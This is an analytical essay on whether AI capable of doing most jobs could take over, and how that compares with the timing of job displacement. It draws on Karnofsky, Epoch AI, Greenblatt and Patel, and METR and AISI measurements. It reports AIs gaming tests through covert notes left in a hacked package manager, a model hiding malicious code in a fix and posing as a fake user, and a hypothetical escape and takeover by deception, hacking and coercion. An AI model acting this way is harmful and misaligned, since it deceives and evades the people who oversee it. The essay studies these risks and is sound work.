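Seizing power takes fewer skills than running an economy, but each of those skills is part of somebody's job. Generals plan campaigns, security testers break into computer networks, and party strategists build coalitions. So perhaps an AI that could do most human work could also take over. If so, AI would be able to seize power no later than it could do most jobs, and probably long before companies had finished replacing their workers.

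The argument has four premises:

1. An AI that can do nearly every job can do the work of generals, hackers, scientists and political strategists.
2. People can copy software, so whoever has one such worker can have as many as the available chips will run, and the copies may work faster than people.
3. The copies could work together against humans.
4. Enough skilled AI workers acting together could gather the resources they needed and overcome their opponents, including any AI on the other side.

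Therefore an AI that can do nearly every job could take over. (It might never try, since the argument is only about ability.)

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion about more capable AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they expect "some form of AI takeover" if AI lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. But only one of their two reasons, a conflict over resources such as energy and raw materials, could lead to a sudden takeover. The other is that competition pushes people and firms to hand decisions to AI voluntarily, which is gradual disempowerment.

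### Karnofsky's population of remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case that human-level AI would be enough to take over. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argues that if AI systems coordinated to overthrow humanity, for whatever reason, they could win, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can only do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, whereas Bostrom and others had imagined one vastly more intelligent than people. In Karnofsky's scenario, the danger comes from how many copies there could be. He compares the copies to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization through the internet.

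There could be so many copies because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, companies train some models on tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen.

Karnofsky took his numbers from an earlier report by Cotra and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. He measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation:

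- Training the AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or roughly 300 million years, since a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. So the computation that trained the AI could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

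The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took 100 days, which is common for leading models, the chips used for training could run about 1.1 billion copies at once. Karnofsky expects that number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to use each chip more efficiently.

### What has happened to his numbers since?

The argument from numbers is weaker if human-level AI arrives sooner, because the computation used to train it would be enough to run fewer copies. Karnofsky's figure for training computation still looks reasonable for 2036, the year he chose. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a forum post, used Epoch AI's code to project the largest possible training runs and got 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP for that year. But the projection for 2026 is only about 10²⁷ FLOP. If someone trained a human-level AI with that much computation,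 and it needed as much computation to run as Karnofsky assumed, his method would give about 300,000 copies for a year instead of 300 million.

In 2022, Karnofsky had to rely on estimates of how much computation a human-level AI might need to run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) started from a real model, GPT-5, and estimated that it was producing about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, but GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million to do a person's workday of METR's software tasks.

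Epoch AI combined the two comparisons to estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Together they would have about 10²⁵ FLOP of computation a day, or roughly 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for each worker, which is a sixth of Karnofsky's figure. But these workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, and GPT-5 couldn't do most jobs.

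A more capable AI might need much more computation per copy. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what happens if AI improves mainly by thinking longer about each task. If each copy needs 100 times as much computation, a company can run only 1% as many copies on the same hardware. That would reduce Epoch AI's figure of 7 million AI workers to 70,000.

**Chips.** Karnofsky counted only the computation used for training, but a company could also run AI workers on its other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from 100,000 two years earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers was based on only 480,000. At the same rate, all of OpenAI's chips could run about 25 million workers, and the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating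 worldwide could run about 230 million. Existing hardware could therefore support a population close to Karnofsky's estimate, but only if every AI chip in the world were used, and the workers could do only tasks within GPT-5's abilities.

Most other estimates are in the millions of copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) says the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies of it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* makes its prediction about AI already well beyond human level.

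| Estimate | What runs the copies | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The computation that trained the first human-level AI, around 2036 | 300 million for a year |
| Tom Davidson, cited in *Counting AGIs* | The chips that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 copies of GPT-4 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, cited in *Counting AGIs* | A training cluster of about 2027 | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed |
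| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | 7 million, on tasks AI can already do |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing power at the end of 2027 | 1 million, thinking 50 times faster than people |

*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) objects that making many copies would be hard, because just storing a model takes dozens of chips. This is less of a limit than it seems, since one set of chips can work on many tasks at once. But the chip requirement does mean that an escaped AI would need to get into data centers, because it couldn't spread itself across ordinary laptops.

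A few million AI copies would be about as large as the workforce of a small country. Karnofsky is surely right that a hostile AI population roughly as large as humanity would be a "civilization-level problem". To take over, a population hundreds of times smaller would have to be more capable than its opponents or grow a great deal before they noticed.

### Average workers and great strategists

AI can reach labor capability without being able to do a military commander's job. Some of the largest occupations in the US are retail sales, cashier work, nursing and moving materials, and an AI that could do all of these might still be very bad at planning a war. *Counting AGIs* suggests that the first human-level products might be only 90–95% general, which would be general enough to spread through most of the economy but perhaps not to do frontier science.

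An AI might be able to do every job but only match the average hacker or diplomat, which is very different from matching the best. In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, the software engineer Steve Newman explains why talent matters most in complicated projects. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Each additional layer of planning makes the difference larger. A takeover would involve many layers, and adding mediocre planners might not help much. Newman thinks even a million copies of Einstein would run into diminishing returns on a single project, because they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments.

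Karnofsky says, though, that the copies might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists and quantitative traders. They would also have some advantages that human teams lack. A team can clone a member that has rare knowledge, and its members may be able to share memories directly. Newman guesses that such advantages could make AIs several times more productive than equally intelligent people.

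An AI could also think longer about its most important decisions. Ord notes that a user can apply 1,000 times the normal computation to one hard problem. By his rule of thumb, that improves performance about as much as 125 times more training would. But thinking longer helps most when there is an objective way to check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and nobody can check a plan for seizing power without trying it.

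The best reply is that AI able to do most jobs might soon lead to AI that is better than the best people. Ryan Greenblatt, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026), says he expects AI to outperform all humans at their jobs, probably within a year after AI research is fully automated. Patel illustrates that standard with an AI that could enter Texas politics in the 1940s and outmaneuver Lyndon Johnson.

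But anyone who gives this reply concedes the objection, because the AI that takes over would be a successor to the one that can do most jobs.

### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky assumes that AIs able to do most jobs would coordinate with each other. In a footnote, he says they would have many ways to do this, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. His argument that they could take over depends heavily on this assumption. Workers vastly outnumber soldiers and police in almost every country, yet they rarely overthrow the government, partly because they want different things and can't easily plan in secret.

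Copies of one AI have the same training, so they are more likely than human workers to have the same goals. But they work for different users, with different instructions and information. Greenblatt says that current models don't pursue high scores consistently and that their behavior depends on context. If a misaligned goal appears only in some situations, many copies won't have it at any given moment.

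Cooperation between different companies' models is harder to explain. In the interview, Patel doubts that training AIs to work well in a team or firm would make billions of them join a worldwide conspiracy. Greenblatt gives several reasons why they might:

- AI companies train new models on data from earlier ones, which can pass on hidden traits. He says that Google DeepMind's models kept sounding depressed even when trained on data from which every depressed-sounding example had been removed.
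- Companies may let their AIs share memories in a form that people can't read, which would give the AIs a private way to communicate.
- The AIs might not need to agree on a plan beforehand. One could start a takeover, and others could decide that it was a good time to join in.

The DeepMind example shows that traits can persist within one company's models, but it is weak evidence that rival companies' models would share a goal.

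There is better evidence that AIs can coordinate without people noticing. Patel describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026. For about a month, AIs inside the company used a hacked package manager, a tool for installing software, to leave each other notes that helped them do well on tests. OpenAI found the scheme after it eventually caused the package manager to fail. But these AIs all benefited from higher scores, whereas a takeover would require them to keep cooperating even when their tasks gave them different goals.

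Large teams can also be inefficient. As mentioned earlier, Ord estimates that doubling the number of agents on a task raises output by 40 to 60%. Going from one copy to a million takes about 20 doublings, so if the pattern held that far, a million copies would produce only about 800 to 12,000 times as much as one. A takeover could be split into many separate tasks, which would reduce the loss, but the copies would then have to coordinate those tasks.

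### Opponents who fight back

Employers and customers usually want a worker to succeed, but people who discover a takeover attempt will try to stop it. Greenblatt describes a case that, as he understands it, came from the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model. The AI offered a public software project a useful fix with malicious code hidden in it. The maintainer noticed and refused. The AI then created a second account and posed as a user who needed the change, but the maintainer refused again. The AI's coding ability was not enough to get the malicious code past an attentive maintainer.

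Lawyers, traders and soldiers all face opponents, so an AI that can do nearly every job should be able to beat some of them. Taking over would be harder, because the AI's opponents could try to switch it off. It is also hard to give an AI practice at long struggles. Patel points out that companies can't easily build a training environment for running a successful business or negotiating a trade deal, so an AI that was excellent at shorter tasks might be poor at these. Greenblatt, however, expects skills to carry over reasonably well if companies train AI on a wide variety of unusual objectives. If Patel is right, AI could do most jobs for some time before it was any good at overcoming people who resisted it.

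People would also have AI on their side. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments won't help if all the AIs are willing to join forces against humans. That's true, but it depends on the third premise. Suppose only OpenAI's models rebelled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, so everyone else had about six to nine times as much. The rebels would start out heavily outnumbered, even though much of that computing power was running other things, such as Instagram's recommendation systems, and weaker models might be of little use in defense.

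This advantage could shrink. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Within five years, they have about 80%. Growiec and Prettner expect small differences between rival AIs to grow, possibly until one dominates the rest, because a better AI can be copied onto all available hardware and can improve itself.

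People also have to believe a defensive AI's warnings. Greenblatt imagines an AI that reports a conspiracy too complicated for people to understand, so they investigate and find nothing. The warning might also come only after the takeover had begun, when people would have to shut down the chips immediately.

### A general without an army

An AI that can do a general's job doesn't command any soldiers until somebody gives it the job. Likewise, an AI that manages money well can't spend a bank's deposits without access to the accounts. Even a developer has limited control over the hardware its AI runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an AI that secretly ran OpenAI would still depend on other companies for most of its chips.

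Karnofsky argues that AIs could establish a "headquarters", property where they could run servers and build equipment without people shutting them down. They could recruit people through promises, deception or threats and have them buy the property. They could take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. If they already operated weapons, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government. Once the AIs could do enough damage from their headquarters, people might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

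He offers these as speculative examples and describes two situations in which they might happen. The one he considers the default resembles Christiano's abrupt failure, in which AIs behave well until society depends on them. Takeover becomes possible in that situation partly because displacement is already well under way.

In the other situation, people allow human-level AI to use only a tiny part of the world's computing power. One AI could then hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and earn money to rent more servers. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This could happen before AI had displaced many workers, but being able to do most jobs wouldn't be enough, because the AI would also have to be very good at hacking and avoiding detection.

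### When does the argument work?

The answer depends on how much work AI can do, how well it does it and how widely people use it.

| What AI can do | Could it take over? |
|---|---|
| Most jobs, about as well as an ordinary worker | Not for that reason alone, since it may lack the skills that matter |
| Everything a skilled remote worker can do, with a few million copies | Possibly, if the copies coordinate in secret and gain enough access before people respond |
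| The same, with hundreds of millions of copies throughout business and the military | Probably, if most of them act together |
| Every job better than the best person | Very likely, unless people have comparable AI that stays on their side |

Doing most jobs requires only the first row, so an AI that can do them wouldn't necessarily be able to take over. The preemption argument could still be right, because AI might go from the first row to the third or fourth while companies are still replacing their workers.

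An AI able to seize power would not necessarily be able to do most jobs, either. Greenblatt argues that AI could radically transform the world if it were good enough at research, robotics and building factories, even if it was not very good at politics. Patel compares this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and Maxim guns but no understanding of Parliament. Such an AI might be able to win a war but be very bad at teaching or sales.

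An AI able to seize power might also have too few copies to replace most workers. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but less than 1% of the world's working population. That many skilled, coordinated AIs might be able to overthrow a government, but they couldn't do most of the world's work.

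## Could automated AI research produce takeover capability before most jobs can be automated?

The job that could matter most for the order of events is the job of building better AI. The route from automating that job to takeover capability has four steps:

1. An AI becomes about as good at AI research as the best people at the company that built it.
2. The company runs many copies of it, and they design and train a better successor.
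3. The successor repeats the process, and after several rounds the company has an AI that outdoes the best people at strategy and hacking as well as at research.
4. Few employers have put the new AI to use yet, so people still do most of the work everywhere else.

If automated AI research produced takeover capability within a year or two, that capability would easily arrive before AI displaced workers across the economy, because hospitals and building firms can't replace most of their staff that quickly. It would be much harder for automated research to make AI good enough to seize power before making it good enough to do most jobs.

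### Why companies might automate AI research early

Companies train AI partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt argues that AI research suits this method well because a computer can score much of it. A company might give a model eight chips and score it on how quickly it trains another model, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, to a fixed standard. Or an engineer might hide a bug in a training program and reward the model for finding it.

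Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways easier to learn this way than mathematics, where AI has already improved very quickly. Someone trying to train a model twice as fast can see when she is halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close she is to a proof. Improvements in AI also tend to add to one another. He expects AIs doing research to be held back more by poor intuition about which experiments will work than by a lack of deep ideas. He thinks current AI can already match a mediocre researcher, though such a researcher isn't much help.

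AI companies also have stronger reasons to automate AI research than any other job. Better research improves every later product. Developers know the work well and can reorganize their own teams without persuading outside customers. AI research requires no license, unlike practicing medicine. As training runs get more expensive, it makes more sense to have existing AI look for improvements before paying for the next run. But these companies also need money for chips, and one way to get it is to sell AI that does other people's jobs.

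### Does progress speed up or fizzle out?

Better AI finds improvements faster, but the easy improvements run out. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask which effect would be stronger if AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. Only software (algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model) could then improve. If progress kept accelerating under these conditions, they would call it a software intelligence explosion.

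The answer depends on a quantity called the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because they can run twice as many copies of the AI or because each copy has improved by an equivalent amount.

To double software once more, the AI researchers have to multiply all the work done so far by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce is now twice as productive, so the time a doubling takes changes by a factor of

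2^(1/*r*) / 2.

If *r* is 1, this factor is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

Eth and Davidson give examples in which the first doubling takes a month. When *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the last and so 1.35 times as long. When *r* = 3, each doubling takes only 1.26 times as much work and 0.63 times as long.

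| Doubling of software | Time if *r* = 0.7 | Time if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
| Total for all five (32 times better) | 300 days | 73 days |

The formula for *r* = 3 gives infinitely many doublings in under three months, but in practice *r* would fall as software approached the limit of what the chips could do. Nobody knows how far above human ability that limit is, though Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect it to be only slightly above the first AI that can automate research.

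Progress that fizzles out could still be dangerous. In the example with *r* = 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think, from a very rough comparison, that this may be similar to a year of recent progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The company would therefore get about one more normal year of progress, but starting from an AI that could already do all AI research. If takeover capability were only that far away, the AI would still reach it.

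### What is the real value of *r*?

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

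These estimates measure only how much less computation or data a program needs to do the same thing. Eth and Davidson raise them to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because AI also learns to do new things. They then lower this to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, chips stay fixed and people don't intervene.

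A range of 0.5 to 2 includes both fizzling and explosion, so we can't use it to predict which will happen. Most of the data also come from fields quite unlike today's language models. But the supply of chips would probably grow rather than stay fixed, which would make acceleration more likely than we would infer from this range.

### A million researchers waiting for chips

AI researchers need chips to run their experiments. If testing an idea takes a thousand chips for a week, adding a million researchers may only lengthen the wait for chips.

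Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Automated researchers could also look for flaws in an experiment before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

Greenblatt thinks the most likely bottleneck is making decisions about the largest experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. He mentions GPT-4.5, which he says people at OpenAI considered a bit of a bust. He expects AI to become good at finding the bugs that ruin large training runs, since people can demonstrate most of them at a small scale. AI may have more trouble choosing which large experiments to run.

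In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labor can replace chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven other economists, calls those findings inconclusive.

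Cunningham and colleagues also point out that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models far more than small ones. In an extreme case, a company that stopped adding chips would keep discovering better algorithms but lack the computation to benefit from them. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they knew more chips were coming. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

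Progress could also stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, half of it for work that AI can optimize and half for work that it can't. If AI makes its half 100 times cheaper, the total falls to $50.5 million. A company could then train about twice as many models for the same money, but further improvements to that half could save at most another $500,000 per model. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

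Training takes time as well. Suppose the first training run after automation takes two months and each new run takes 90% as long as the one before. The company could then complete any number of runs within 20 months. If each run took 75% as long as the last, eight months would be enough. Eth and Davidson use this arithmetic to argue that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. But the runs have to keep getting shorter, and shortening them uses up some of the efficiency gains that could have made the models better.

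*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. AI would become central to its own development, but adding more agents and chips to a problem would lead to increasing waste and repetition.

Greenblatt's median estimate is that the first year of automated research would bring four or five years of progress at the current pace. He shows how demanding this is by comparing GPT-3, a model from 2020, with Anthropic's Mythos, which he estimates took a little over 1,000 times as much computation to train. Getting from GPT-3 to Mythos in a year using only GPT-3's computation would require better methods to make up that whole difference. He thinks five years of overall progress would require about eight years' worth of progress in algorithms. Progress that fast seems possible but far from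 certain, since it would take an enormous number of discoveries to make up for the lack of additional chips.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI's contribution to research can already sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research**, which is how much algorithms improve, in percentage terms, when research effort rises by 1%. This is close to Eth and Davidson's *r*. They use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
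- **The boost from better AI**, which is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- **The gain from better algorithms**, which they put at 6.5. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. The first and third multiply to 6.5, so the second must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

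To estimate the actual boost, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen roughly tenfold.

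So the feedback was only about three-fifths as strong as it needed to be. That estimate is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate and because an engineer's own tasks are only part of AI research.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the boost is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

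The boost could also rise sharply as people stop being the bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that divides its budget between people and machines. Making machines slightly better at the tasks they already do speeds up research in proportion to their share of the budget. If that share is a tenth, a 10% improvement speeds up research by only about 1%. The share tends to grow as machines take over more tasks, but it shrinks if they only get better at the same ones, because the remaining human tasks then take up more of the budget. The feedback could therefore be weak while AI does half of the research and much stronger when it does all of it. Although a calculation from 2026 is good evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, it is weak evidence about what full automation would do.

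Revenue might sustain the acceleration if software alone can't. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data needed to improve it further. A company that depended on this loop would have to sell a lot of AI labor, so displacement would advance together with AI's abilities and be further along by the time takeover became possible. But AI's abilities could still advance ahead of displacement, because investors currently provide most of the money AI companies spend, and they can pay for chips years before the AI replaces any workers.

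### Would skill at research carry over to politics and war?

Even a strong feedback loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop does not require broad capabilities to improve. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, mostly in areas where results are easy to check, such as software, mathematics and games.

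Automated AI research would improve some of the abilities needed for takeover more easily than others. A program can check whether an attempt to break into a computer succeeded, so AI might become superhuman at hacking early. But strategy, the ability a takeover would most depend on, is also one of the hardest to train, because nobody can fight a war thousands of times to find out which plans work.

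Patel thinks AI became good at programming largely because companies spent billions of dollars turning expert judgment into training exercises. No such exercises exist for doing what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs did. He compares an AI without this training to a brilliant new graduate who is put in charge of negotiating with Iran and doesn't know what to do.

Greenblatt replies that the AI wouldn't need to know a field in advance if its training had made it very good at learning on the job. Such an AI could join the chipmaker TSMC and learn the work there without having been trained to make chips.

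As evidence, he says that in about an hour, current models can learn a large codebase as well as a person might in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from a year or two earlier matched perhaps a day of human learning. He also says AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4 at tasks that are hard to check, such as writing essays.

AI's progress at coding shows that it is getting better at learning on the job, but computers can check code, and an AI working on code doesn't face an opponent trying to deceive it. AI's progress at writing essays is more relevant evidence that its skills transfer to other kinds of work, but writing a better essay is still a long way from outmaneuvering a government.

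Patel and Greenblatt also disagree about how much expert data matters. Greenblatt guesses that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computation as on data, and concludes that data is not the main driver of progress. Patel answers that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that something can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending, but Greenblatt's stronger point is that AI can now build many of the training exercises itself, and that knowing which exercises to build has mattered more than hiring more experts. If so, automated research could supply much of its own training material in fields where a computer can score the results, but it would help far less with work like Kissinger's diplomacy, where a computer can't.

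Advanced robots and weapons might make up for a lack of political skill, but building them would take factories as well as research. That would give people more time to notice and job displacement more time to spread.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject the idea that AI will affect the economy mainly through research. They attribute this idea to people including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Three of the five benefits that Amodei describes in an essay on AI's promise come from research in biology, neuroscience and economics.

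Erdil and Barnett argue that research has historically contributed only about 20% of the growth in labor productivity, so automating it would add less than people expect. They also think a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks. Besides reasoning, it involves working independently for long periods, handling images and other material as well as text, and keeping track of a lot of information. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most other jobs, and using it for those jobs will create far more value than using it for research.

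If they are right that an AI able to replace AI researchers could also replace most other workers, labor capability will arrive no later than step 1 of the route. Takeover capability would then have to come later, unless AI could seize power without being able to do all AI research.

There are three reasons to doubt that the abilities will arrive at the same time. Companies can train AI specifically for research, as Greenblatt describes, so it may master that job before other jobs that use similar skills. AI research also takes place on computers, so an AI could replace every researcher at Google DeepMind and still lack the robots that manual jobs require. Finally, AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job.

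Erdil and Barnett's argument that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary jobs has less bearing on takeover. A year of secret research might add almost nothing to the economy and still produce an AI able to defeat a country's defenses. They could therefore be right about economic value even if the first AI able to seize power comes out of a laboratory.

### What if both abilities arrive together?

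The more automated research speeds up AI progress, the less time there may be between AI that can do AI research and AI that can do everything else. Greenblatt expects that AI will probably outperform people at all jobs within a year of fully automating AI research. If he is right, and automated research does produce AI that could seize power, AI that could replace human labor across the economy would arrive at almost the same time.

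*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* describes how this might look to workers. As the most talented developers concentrate on skills that speed up AI research, for a year or two publicly available models could be much worse at other work than developers could make them. In this account, AI falls behind at teaching mainly because developers are focused elsewhere, so it could catch up quickly once they turned to it. Automation would then reach teachers and novelists more abruptly than it reached researchers.

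Suppose AI automates research in January, becomes able to do most jobs in August and becomes able to seize power in October. A school district could hardly choose a supplier in those last two months, let alone replace its teachers. Most people would therefore still be employed when an AI became able to take over, as they would if the two abilities arrived in the opposite order.

Delays in releasing new models would widen the gap between the AI that developers have and the AI that employers can use. Patel says that Anthropic's employees had Mythos in February 2026 and that the public got it around June. At the current pace, a four-month delay leaves the public four months of progress behind. At Greenblatt's four or five years of progress per year, the same delay would leave the public behind by 16 to 20 months of progress at today's pace. The company's internal AI could then be able to seize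 power while the AI available to employers still couldn't do most jobs, even if the internal model could do both.

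## How far ahead is AI in coding, AI research and cyber offense?

A takeover could come long before displacement if AI became superhuman at hacking and research while it was still bad at ordinary jobs. Tests from 2026 show that AI is much better at coding and cyber offense than at ordinary jobs, and less clearly better at AI research. The best models can now finish self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

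### How METR measures software skill

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may not work for two hours. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

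METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to length. In simplified notation, the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

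1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In spring 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 4 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These figures make *b* about 1, which would give the model a 90% chance of success on tasks of about an hour and three quarters, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so the ten-minute figure is only an extrapolation. Still, an AI that had to avoid every mistake would be much less capable than its 50% horizon suggests, unless it could catch its own errors.

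An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an employee's work. The people METR times are new to each project, and someone who knew the project would be faster. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer aims. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

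Even within software, a task's length is a crude guide to its difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The tests are running out

A test can't show how good a model is once the model passes nearly all of it. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. By May, it had added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

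METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on a report in The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

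The "week" figure is less reliable than the earlier ones because METR estimated most of the human times in the new set rather than measuring them. Measuring them would be slow and expensive. If two specialists each did 50 tasks that take 32 hours apiece, they would need 3,200 hours in total.

### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar method for cyber offense. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time.

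In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019 to early 2025 (METR) | 7 months | 3.3 times |
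| Software, from late 2024 (AISI's calculation from METR's data) | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| Software, November 2026 update (METR, as Faisal reports it) | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Cyber offense, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber offense, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 6 times |

Up to February 2026, AI's hacking ability was improving at about the same rate as its other software skills. AISI has since had the same trouble as METR in measuring progress. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

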